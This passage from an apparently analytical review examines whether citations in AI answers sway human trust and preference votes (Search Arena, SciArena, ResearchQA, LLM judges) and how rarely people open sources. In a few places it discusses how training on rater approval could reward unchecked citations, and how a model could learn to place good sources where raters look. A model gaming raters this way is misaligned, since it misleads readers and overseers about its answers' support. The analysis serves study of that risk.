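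People can also detect a wrong answer without any sources if its explanation contradicts itself. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions weren't randomly assigned, so the three questions may have differed in other ways, but nineteen participants wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself.

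*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a chatbot that analyses data. Its citations link a claim to the analysis steps behind it, and a floating window shows those steps and their results. In one crowdsourced experiment, participants tended to judge correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, participants judged incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the program code. The window probably helped, since readers could see the evidence without working through code. As in Kim's experiment, the citations led to real evidence that revealed the errors.

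The effect of an irrelevant source is less clear. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study presented in November 2025, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Each answer linked either to a page that supported it or to an unrelated page, and in half of the trials the answer began with "I'm not sure". Without that warning, participants adopted 63.3% of answers with a supporting link and 60.0% of those with an unrelated one. Among answers whose source they had viewed, the figures were 57.8% and 16.1%.

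This result would be expected if an unopened bad link works as well as a good one, but six people are too few to establish that, and the numbers are hard to reconcile. Together with the rest of the data, they imply that, among answers whose links they had not viewed, participants adopted about 99% of those with an unrelated link and only 62% of those with a supporting link. People can't know which kind of link an answer has without viewing it, so something other than the links must have affected the results.

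### Reasoning traces and explanations

Besides citations, many AI systems show a reasoning trace (the text a model generates before its final answer) or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether displays like these help people spot wrong answers that they can't check themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a very hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most participants could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

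Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer, and the other four each saw the answer with a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
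| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, showing people a trace or a one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points. Acceptance of wrong answers stayed the same with a trace and rose by less than 4 points with an explanation. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the main text gives no significance tests. These results don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, the group that saw only the answer did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other four groups.

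The participants' opinions of the material are more relevant to training on approval. They said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the arguments on both sides and 56.5% for the reasoning trace. They also accepted the most wrong answers with the type of explanation they most often found helpful. The groups are too small for this to be strong evidence, but it resembles the difference between ratings and decisions in Kim's experiment.

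It may matter whether the material shown with an answer lets people judge for themselves or presents an argument for a conclusion. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging AI answers: the full source article, a few paragraphs retrieved from it, and an explanation written by a language model. People given the explanation missed more errors. They trusted the explanation no more than others trusted the article or paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that produced the answers more. A citation falls somewhere between these aids, because it points to the source text but leaves the reader to go and read it.

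*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that recommends work schedules and found that explanations didn't significantly change how often participants accepted the recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. Participants still valued the explanations and spent more time looking at that part of the screen.

### Trust in an answer and belief in a false one

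Higher trust in cited answers doesn't by itself mean that citations make people believe false things. Ding and colleagues never assessed whether GPT-4's answers were right. If most of them were, the citations may have brought people's trust closer to what the answers deserved, even when the links were random. We also can't infer from the rise of 0.09 on a seven-point scale in Li and Aral's experiment how many people would change their minds.

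This matters less than it might seem for the argument about training, because that argument's first premise is only about approval. But whether readers are harmed depends on their beliefs and decisions, and the experiments leave out a comparison that is important for assessing these.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Sohn and colleagues report the comparison needed to tell whether an irrelevant citation makes people believe a false claim. Suppose an AI says that water boils at 93 °C on Mont Blanc, when the correct figure is 84 °C. The test would compare belief in the 93 °C answer when it cites a page about fountain pens with belief in the same answer when it cites nothing. Kim and colleagues varied whether the answer was true, but the support varied with it, since their accurate pages tended to back the right answers and contradict the wrong ones. They had no set of wrong answers with irrelevant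 links, and none in which an unreliable page agreed with the mistake, such as a hiking blog that gives 93 °C. Sohn and colleagues varied both the truth of the answer and the relevance of the link, but they don't report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven language models, rather than people, on 220,564 prompts. They combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in a balanced design, which they describe as the first of its kind.

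Li and Aral accidentally came close to making the missing comparison. While collecting Google's answers, they noticed that two were inaccurate. The answer about fighting inflation included measures against deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. The answer about vaccines recommended a regular booster for people aged 19 to 26, but the cited article gave a much wider age range. Li and Aral left both answers out of the test of bad references because neither had a valid version to use as a baseline, but they kept them in the comparison of answers with and without references. References made no significant difference to trust in the vaccine answer, but they significantly increased trust in three answers, including the one about inflation.

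## What preference votes show about citations

Developers usually train models on people's choices between two answers, not on trust ratings for a single answer. Researchers have analysed three public collections of such choices between answers with citations, and the results conflict. The general public tended to vote for answers that had more irrelevant citations, while scientists tended to vote against answers that had more irrelevant or contradicting ones.

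### Votes by the public

The public votes come from Search Arena, a section of the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena that Miroyan and colleagues opened in March 2025. Visitors type in a question, and two anonymous models search the web and answer side by side, with clickable citations. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. In seven weeks the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a specific fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or troubleshooting, which often have no single correct answer. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

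To find out which features of an answer go with winning, Miroyan and colleagues added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had developed this method to separate a model's ability from the length and formatting of its answers:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γz)))

Here r is the general strength of the model that wrote the answer, z measures how much more of some feature answer A has than answer B, and γ is the coefficient to estimate. Li and colleagues calculate z by dividing the difference between the amounts of the feature in the two answers by the sum of those amounts. Six citations against four gives a z of 0.2, while 21 against 19 gives 0.05.

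The strength terms matter because the companies' models differ in many ways. In Miroyan and colleagues' first analysis, Perplexity's models cited the most sources, while OpenAI's cited the fewest and ranked last. Without the strength terms, γ would also reflect any other advantages Perplexity's models had over OpenAI's.

The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. Miroyan and colleagues also counted pairs of a claim and the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.285 for pairs in which the page supported the claim and 0.273 for pairs in which it was irrelevant. Pairs in which the page contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If two models are equally strong and z is 1, the answer with more irrelevant citations has a 1/(1 + exp(−0.273)), or 57%, chance of winning. The chance for the answer with more supporting citations also rounds to 57%.

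The size of that difference isn't entirely clear. If z is the difference divided by the sum, a z of 1 means that only one answer has irrelevant citations, which is the largest difference possible. But Miroyan and colleagues say only that they used "normalized differences", and analysts often rescale features so that one unit is a standard deviation. In that case, the 57% would apply to a fairly ordinary difference.

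### How Search Arena measured support

The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from a much smaller sample than the other two. Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, 780 in all, and downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to split the answers into claims with their links and compare each claim with its page. They told it to label each claim as supported by the page, contradicted by it or "completely irrelevant" to it.

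None of these labels fits a page that is on the right subject but doesn't establish the claim. When the researchers looked at pairs Gemini had marked irrelevant, they found tangential sources, invented connections and claims that differed subtly from the page. The "irrelevant" label therefore covers pages that come close to supporting the claim as well as pages about something else, and a voter could easily miss a subtle mismatch even after opening the page. Human experts validated some of the labels, but the paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with Gemini.

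With 780 votes, each coefficient has a standard error of at least 2/√780, or about 0.07, and the difference between two coefficients has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The true coefficient for supporting citations could therefore be 0.2 higher than the one for irrelevant citations. On a conference poster, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources", but these data are not enough to establish that. The lack of a detected effect for contradicting citations is also weak evidence for this conclusion, especially if such citations are rare.

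Answer length is a bigger problem, because Miroyan and colleagues report no control for it when they compare supporting and irrelevant citations. Their first analysis, on about 7,000 votes, included length, number of citations and type of source together. Only length and number of citations remained significant, so length doesn't fully explain why answers with more citations win. But a longer answer makes more claims, so it will usually have more citations of both kinds, supporting and irrelevant. If voters liked long answers and ignored the links, both coefficients would still be positive and probably similar, which is what the analysis found.

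Votes seem to have depended somewhat on the kind of source cited. With the number of citations held constant, voters favoured answers that cited technology sites, blogs and forums, or social media, and disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia. These effects were small, with coefficients between 0.057 and 0.073 in size. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date. In their example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one that cited Wikipedia. The voter may have noticed the name of the site, or only that the answer was more current.

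The number of citations affected votes most on requests for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, 402 participants chose which of two sentences should have a citation, and they chose medical sentences most often. Wanting a citation for a medical claim doesn't mean a person can judge whether the one provided is good.

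Miroyan and colleagues also compared models with and without web search. In Search Arena, they entered Gemini 2.5 Pro without search against models with search, and it lost 126 votes, won 90 and tied 99. On the general-purpose part of the site, they compared it with a version of itself that had search, and turned off inline citations to avoid biasing the votes. The two versions did about equally well, with 143 votes for the one with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. The opponents and questions also differed between the two settings, so these results don't show whether citations made the difference.

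Miroyan and colleagues later wrote that references make answers feel credible "even if users don't click the links". This is a reasonable guess, but their published analysis contains no data on clicks.

### Votes by scientists

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its main voters were 102 researchers from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The site has collected 20,832 votes. On a sample of 400 comparisons, a second expert in a related field agreed with the original vote 82% of the time, and researchers who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time.

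In Search Arena, each system finds its own sources. SciArena instead searches a large collection of papers and gives both models the 30 most relevant extracts, and each model can cite any of them. A language model then puts both answers into the same plain-text format, so voters can't choose an answer for its bullet points or bold type.

Zhao and colleagues ran their own analysis of citations and compared it with Search Arena's. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to decide whether each citation supported the answer, and put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category.

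| Coefficient | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | See above |

In SciArena, more irrelevant or contradicting citations lower an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 46%, and more supporting citations raise it to about 54%. These effects nearly cancel out, so adding equal numbers of both barely changes an answer's chance of winning. This fits the very small coefficient for the number of citations.

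Because the category combines irrelevant citations with ones that contradict the answer, the researchers may have penalised only the contradicting ones. But length can't explain the negative coefficient. SciArena's voters also preferred longer answers, though less strongly, and longer answers tend to have more citations of every kind, so this preference would have made the coefficient more positive.

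The researchers may also have disliked the answers for other faults, since a model that misreads its papers will probably write a worse answer in other ways. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 comparisons in which both answers were poor or a leading model lost. They found that conflict with the cited papers was one of the five most common failures, which also included missing the point of the question and misunderstanding technical terms.

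### More sources but fewer citations

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined the SciArena votes more closely. They used 12,249 comparisons in which both answers had citations and one of them won, along with 169 comparisons from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025). For *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues generated research questions from survey articles and recruited 31 annotators in eight fields, nearly all of them PhD students. The annotators compared answers from two small commercial models, gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, and agreed with each other 84% of the time.

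Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from the diversity of the sources. They measured diversity with Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has four citations and a diversity of 2. If it cites the same four papers twice each, the number of citations doubles to eight, but diversity is still 2. Eight citations to eight different papers give a diversity of 3. If five of the eight citations go to one paper and the other three go to one paper each, diversity falls to about 1.5.

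They then fitted a regression to estimate the effect of each measure while holding the other constant. The regression also controlled for length and for how much of one answer's content was missing from the other. For SciArena, it included the age of the sources and allowed for differences between models, subjects and types of question. The results show how much an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on a measure grows by one standard deviation.

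In SciArena, more diverse sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while more citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In ResearchQA, more diverse sources raised it by 11.7 points and more citations lowered it by 6.5 points. The age of the sources made no significant difference.

ResearchQA's answers use numbered citations with a list of references at the end. Sometimes the two don't match, because a number has no entry in the list or the text never cites an entry. More of these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Mismatches are visible in the answer itself, so this result doesn't show that people check whether a source supports a claim.

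Some of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for diversity in SciArena runs from 0.06 to 3.51 points, and the one for the number of citations in ResearchQA runs from −12.88 to −0.05, so both results are barely significant.

Another weakness of the ResearchQA analysis is that every comparison is between the same two models, and the regression doesn't control for which model wrote which answer. If annotators preferred one model because it wrote more clearly, and that model also cited more diverse sources, the regression would attribute some of that preference to diversity. The effect of length is a reason to suspect something like this. A longer answer gained 21.4 points in ResearchQA, but length had no significant effect in the same kind of regression for SciArena.

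### LLM judges on the same answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge in place of human raters because it's cheaper. Hou and colleagues showed four open-weight models the same pairs of answers, with each pair in both orders, and asked them to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the appropriate use of citations. The human annotators had access to the cited sources, but the models saw only the answers. One of the four, Skywork-Critic, was specially trained as a reward model.

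The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| | People | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena: diversity of sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| SciArena: number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| SciArena: length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
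| ResearchQA: diversity of sources | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | (+4.4) | (+0.3) |
| ResearchQA: number of citations | −6.5 | (+0.7) | (+1.5) | (−0.7) | (−2.3) |
| ResearchQA: mismatched references | −10.1 | (+0.1) | (−2.3) | (+0.4) | (+1.2) |
| ResearchQA: length | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | (+2.0) |

On SciArena, all four judges favoured diverse sources more strongly than people did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork penalised extra citations heavily, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. A developer who replaced one judge with another could therefore reward quite different citation habits.

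None of the judges significantly penalised mismatched references, although people did. The gap is surprising because even a simple program could spot a mismatch.

The judges also often disagree with people about which answer is better. Zhao and colleagues tested models on 2,000 SciArena votes, and the best, OpenAI's o3, picked the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time. In ResearchQA, the best judge that simply compared the two answers agreed with the annotators 71% of the time.

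Hou and colleagues then ran an experiment on the judges. For each ResearchQA pair, they randomly chose one answer and altered only its list of references. They changed each publication year to a future year in one version and to a random wrong year from the past in another. They also tried shuffling the words in each title, and swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles.

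The first three changes made every judge less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the addresses had a smaller effect of 2.0 to 4.0 points, which was significant for only two of the judges. This is worrying because a swapped link sends the reader to the wrong paper, which is worse than a wrong year. The judges could not open the links, so they could detect a swap only from the text of the address.

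All four judges penalised wrong past years more than future years, even though a future year is obviously wrong. Hou and colleagues conclude that the judges are sensitive to changes in the references, but that it's unclear how much their preferences depend on whether the references are valid. Because the researchers chose at random which answer to alter, the experiment shows that the changes caused the judges' preferences to shift, whereas none of the analyses of human votes can show causation.

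### Reconciling the results

Search Arena's voters preferred more citations and Hou's preferred fewer, but these results needn't conflict. When diversity stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat the same sources. Search Arena's analysis has no measure of diversity, and Miroyan and colleagues use "number of citations" and "number of cited sources" interchangeably. Their coefficient of 0.209 may therefore mainly reflect a preference for more sources. Someone could prefer six sources to three and still find it tiresome to see the same paper cited after every sentence.

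The estimated effect of the number of citations on SciArena votes depends on the choice of controls. Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive effect, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one using many of the same votes but controlling for diversity, length and content.

This doesn't settle whether scientists like an extra source. Adding a new source usually raises both diversity and the number of citations. If both rose by one standard deviation, an answer's chance of winning would fall by about 1.8 points in SciArena and rise by about 5.2 in ResearchQA. But one new source would raise the two measures by different amounts, and Hou and colleagues don't give the standard deviations needed to calculate the net effect.

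The disagreement about irrelevant citations is harder to resolve, because Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims. Expertise may explain it. A researcher who sees a familiar paper cited for a result it doesn't contain can object without opening it, whereas someone asking Search Arena about laptops probably doesn't know what is on the cited pages.

How the sites find sources may also matter. In Search Arena, a system that searches more thoroughly may write a more complete answer and cite more pages, some of them irrelevant. Voters could then prefer the answer for its completeness. In SciArena, both models get the same extracts, so extra citations are a weaker sign of search quality.

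If expertise explains the difference, developers could improve their training data by hiring raters who know the subject. If the search process or length explains it, Search Arena's voters may never have been impressed by irrelevant links. The sites differ in their voters, questions, search process, formatting and method of labelling citations, so comparing them can't separate the explanations.

### Testing citations with randomised votes

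Li and colleagues acknowledge that analyses of this kind are observational. In their example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better, so an effect of quality is mistaken for an effect of length. They planned to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

Whether irrelevant citations cause people to vote for an answer can affect what a reward model learns from those votes. The model learns whatever predicts the votes, and it uses the whole answer as input. If voters like completeness, and irrelevant citations merely tend to accompany it, the model may learn to recognise completeness directly. Adding irrelevant links to a poor answer would then do little to raise its score. This matters in practice because, according to Miroyan and colleagues' poster, developers have already used the Search Arena data in training,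 for example for the open model Olmo 3.

A randomised version of Search Arena could test whether adding links to an answer wins it more votes. The site would remove the links from both answers, choose one answer at random, and add to it either links to pages that support its claims or the same number of links to pages that don't. The text would stay the same, so neither length nor completeness could explain a difference in the votes. If links had no effect, the answer with links would win half the time.

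Such an experiment wouldn't need an unusual amount of data. Leaving out ties, about 400 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a 57% win rate for answers with irrelevant links. Distinguishing a 57% win rate for supporting links from a 54% win rate for irrelevant ones would take about 4,300 votes for each kind, or 8,600 in total. Search Arena collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks, although some were ties.

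The researchers could use related pages that don't support the answer, as well as completely unrelated ones. They could also vary how often the answer repeats the same source, which would directly test Hou's finding about repeated citations.

Search Arena has already randomised whether citations appear in the provider's own format or a standard one. In the first 7,000 votes, the standard format had a coefficient of 0.044, enough to raise an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 51%, but in the full dataset the format made no significant difference. Randomising the links would be technically similar but harder to justify ethically, since visitors come to the site with real questions and might rely on the answers. Researchers could tell paid raters about the false links afterwards, but those raters would be judging answers to questions they hadn't asked.

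## How often people open and check the sources

Readers can see a citation, hover over it, open it, and compare the page with the claim. In the Mont Blanc example, the wrong answer links to an alpine club. A reader who hovers over the link learns the club's web address, and one who opens it can see that the club is real and that the page is about mountains. The reader has to look for a boiling point to discover that the page doesn't give one. Only comparing the page with the claim counts as checking, and researchers can rarely observe it because a browser can record that someone opened a page but not what they were looking for.

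Click rates still help test the second premise, that raters seldom check sources. Unless the answer quotes a source, people have to open it to compare it with the claim, so the share who open a source is usually an upper limit on the share who check it. People can also notice a mistake without checking the source, for example because they know the subject.

### Clicks on the sources in Google's summaries

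The best evidence on ordinary use comes from 900 US adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to results pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

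*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the same data in more detail. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. If 18% of those pages had an overview, the 1% click rate amounts to only about 160 clicks.

The researchers also had to infer these clicks. They ran the same searches again in April, saved up to three sources from each overview, and counted a click if the next address a participant had visited matched one of them. This method misses clicks on a fourth or later source, and on any source that Google had dropped from the overview by April. It can also overcount, because if a page appeared both in the overview and among the ordinary results, the researchers credited the click to the overview. Some participants may never have seen a source, since on a phone Google may hide them all until the user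 taps "Show more".

The difference between 8% and 15% could be due to the searches themselves, because Google shows overviews more often for long queries and questions. Chapekis and colleagues found that the difference remained after controlling for this, but an experiment is more convincing. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in desktop Chrome and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, a change that hardly anyone noticed.

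On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, while people whose extension had removed it made 0.61. The overviews reduced these clicks by 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. The overviews also raised the share of searches without any outside click from 54% to 72%. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved about the same. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page. When Google put the overview lower down, people made 0.68 clicks per search with it and 0.69 without it.

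This drop in clicks doesn't measure a change in checking, because the clicks could be on any outside link and people without an overview had no AI answer to check. The experiment does show that many people read the overview instead of a page they would otherwise have opened. Some of those pages would have contradicted the overview, so people lose a chance to find its mistakes by accident.

In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported that citations inside the overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. They don't say whether that total includes clicks from searches without an overview. If it doesn't, people clicked about 3 citations per 100 overviews (8% of 0.38). If it does, the figures in their earlier draft imply about 10 per 100. Both rates are higher than Pew's, but everyone in the experiment used a desktop computer, and opening several sources from one overview counted as several clicks.

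A third group in the experiment had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search for people using ordinary Google. A conversation can include several questions, so the gap per question may be larger. But many people in this group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to rely on AI answers.

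An industry study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk found higher click rates than Pew, but it measured the percentage of people who clicked rather than the percentage of visits with a click. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* reports that 7.4% of desktop searchers and 19% of mobile searchers in the study clicked on a citation. Someone with a 1% chance of clicking on each visit has about an 8% chance of clicking at least once in eight visits, so the desktop figure might be consistent with Pew's. Reaching the mobile figure at the same rate would take about 21 visits per person.

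It is harder to measure how many people look at the citations at all. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 36 people using copies of Google results pages in a laboratory. Participants engaged significantly more with the AI text than with the ordinary results, but the researchers had removed the links from the AI text because the links interfered with the eye-tracking equipment. Search Engine Journal published an analysis of cursor movements in 846,000 US Google sessions from February and March 2026, which found that people stayed on Google longer when an AI overview appeared. They may have been reading more carefully, but they spent that time on Google's page, not on the sources.

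### References on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has linked to sources for much longer than AI systems have. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers of the English edition used these links during four weeks in March and April 2019 (*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, 2020). Readers opened a reference on 0.29% of visits to pages with references, or about 1 in 300. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited, 93% received no clicks during the four weeks.

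Hovering was more common. On 1.4% of page views, readers held the cursor over a footnote number and kept the box of source details open for more than a second. Only 6.5% of hovers had a click on the footnote number as the next recorded action. After such a click, readers on desktop computers went on to open a source 34% of the time.

Most readers who opened a reference were probably looking for information the article lacked, not checking its claims. Piccardi and colleagues matched short articles with long ones similar in topic, popularity and number of citations. On average, readers opened a reference on 0.68% of visits to the short articles and 0.27% of visits to the long ones. When an article grew substantially between October 2018 and April 2019, its readers also became less likely to open its references. Readers were more likely to click on references about deaths, marriages and families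 than on those about awards, which looks more like curiosity than doubt.

Wikipedia can cope when very few readers check sources because they share the same pages. If a page gets 100,000 views, a rate of 0.29% means readers open a source on about 290 of them, and anyone who finds a mistake can correct it for later readers. Editors also check sources as part of their work, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded them from their data. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader. If that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will, and even if they find a mistake, the next person who asks may get the same one.

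People in experiments hover over and open sources much more often than people in ordinary use.

| Study | What it counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hovering over a footnote on Wikipedia (desktop) | 1.4% of page views |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Opening a reference on Wikipedia | 0.29% of page views |
| Pew Research Center | Opening a source in an AI Overview | 1% of visits |
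| Ding and colleagues (experiment) | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Kim and colleagues (experiment) | Opening a source | 26% of answers with sources |

Participants in Kim's experiment opened a source for only 26% of the answers that had any. This figure is the best guide here to what raters might do, because the participants had to answer hard questions and knew that researchers would look at their answers, while somebody who asks Google when a shop closes has little reason to open a source. The participants checked the sources for at most 26% of these answers, since opening one of three links doesn't mean reading that page or the other two.

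### What evaluation protocols ask of raters

WebGPT's 2021 procedure made it unusually easy for raters to compare claims with evidence, because the model's extracts appeared with each answer and raters didn't need to open or hover over anything. Raters who followed the instructions to judge whether claims were supported would catch any that went beyond their extracts.

The weakness of this design is that the model chose the extracts. A rater could compare a claim perfectly with its extract and still not learn that most other pages contradicted it. The WebGPT team worried about this kind of cherry-picking. It's also unclear how often raters made the comparison, because the interface usually let them skip the detailed annotations.

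Search Arena requires much less of its voters. Miroyan and colleagues describe an interface with clickable citations and an expandable list of references, but people can vote at any point in the conversation without opening a source. The published dataset includes the votes, the conversations, the models' identities and system records such as the web addresses each model retrieved. Miroyan and colleagues don't list clicks among its contents, and the retrieved addresses don't show which sources voters opened.

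Hou and colleagues report that the annotators for SciArena and ResearchQA "had access to the cited sources". This doesn't show that they opened any, and Hou's regressions have no term for whether they did. Access is poor evidence of checking, given the 26% in Kim's experiment.

SciArena's annotators were trained researchers judging answers in their own fields, so they may well have checked more sources than Search Arena's visitors did. But they may also have known the cited papers already, so their votes against badly sourced answers don't show that they opened them.

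### How long checking would take

Raters probably don't check every citation, partly because checking takes time. If each answer has eight citations, and it takes two minutes to open a source, find the relevant part and compare it with the claim, checking one answer takes 16 minutes and checking both answers in a comparison takes 32.

Eight is a realistic number. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four generative search engines and found an average of 9 citations in the answers that had any. Averages also vary a lot between systems. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* reports the following (*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) used about 600 prompts per system), with the checking times calculated at two minutes per citation:

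| System | Average citations per answer | Time to check one answer | Time to check a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.88 | 14 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Google AI Overviews | 12.06 | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Perplexity | 16.35 | 33 minutes | 65 minutes |

WebGPT's raters spent about ten minutes on each pair of answers. If each answer had eight citations, they would have had less than 38 seconds per citation, even if they spent no time reading the answers. The team collected roughly 21,500 comparisons and used about 16,000 of them to train the reward model. Fully checking all 21,500 at 32 minutes each would take about 11,500 hours, compared with about 3,600 hours at ten minutes.

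The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking a citation takes two minutes. At 30 seconds per citation, a rater could check all sixteen in eight minutes. That pace might be possible if the interface showed the relevant passage beside each claim, as WebGPT's did, or if several citations pointed to the same page. Two minutes is probably too short for a long scientific paper that the rater hasn't read.

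Volunteers have even less reason to spend this long. On Search Arena, answers to simple factual questions had an average of 5.7 citations, so checking the citations in a pair of answers would take about 23 minutes. Few people would spend that long checking a simple fact such as a painter's birth year. The median Google AI Overview in Pew's data had 67 words, which takes about 20 seconds to read, while checking three sources would take six minutes. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*, the write-up of Indig and van Buskirk's study, gives average viewing times of 30 to 45 seconds.

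A rater could save time by checking a few citations at random. If four of an answer's eight citations are bad, one check has a 50% chance of finding a bad one, and three checks have a 93% chance. Three checks per answer would take 12 minutes for a pair of answers, not much longer than WebGPT's raters spent. But if only one of the eight is bad, three checks will find it 37.5% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good at identifying answers with very poor sourcing, but they can't reliably distinguish a good answer from a nearly perfect one.

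The choice of which source to check has to be random. Raters who pick for themselves may open the first link or the one with the most familiar name, and a model could learn to put its best source where raters tend to look.

### What a platform would have to record

Platforms could use fairly ordinary software to measure how often raters open sources. Wikipedia's logging tool recorded hovers, clicks on footnotes and clicks on references, and grouped them by browser tab. Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded scrolling, clicks, and the time people spent on the pages they opened.

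A voting site would need similar records for each citation, including whether it appeared on the rater's screen. It would also need the time of the vote, because a rater who opens a source after voting can't have used it to decide. It should also save a copy of the page as the rater saw it. Pew's researchers had to reconstruct search pages weeks later, and without a saved copy, anyone who later checks whether the sources supported the claims will have the same problem.

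Clicks and reading times still don't show whether a rater compared the page with the claim. The platform could ask raters to highlight the passage that supports each claim, or report that they couldn't find one. This would produce good evidence about the citations, but it wouldn't show how often raters check when nobody asks them to, because the request makes them check.

A platform could estimate that by replacing a few links with links to pages that are on the right topic but don't support the claim, and giving raters a button for reporting bad citations. Suppose a separate group is first asked to check every link and reports 90% of the planted citations, while ordinary raters report 18%. Ordinary raters then properly checked about 18/90, or 20%, of the planted citations. This assumes that raters report every bad citation they notice and can't recognise one without opening it.

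The second assumption may not hold for experts, but click records would show when it doesn't. If SciArena's researchers reported planted citations mostly after opening them, their votes against badly sourced answers would probably reflect checking. If they reported just as many without opening them, their votes would reflect what they already knew, and raters from outside the field couldn't replace them just by taking more time.

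## Why an unread citation persuades

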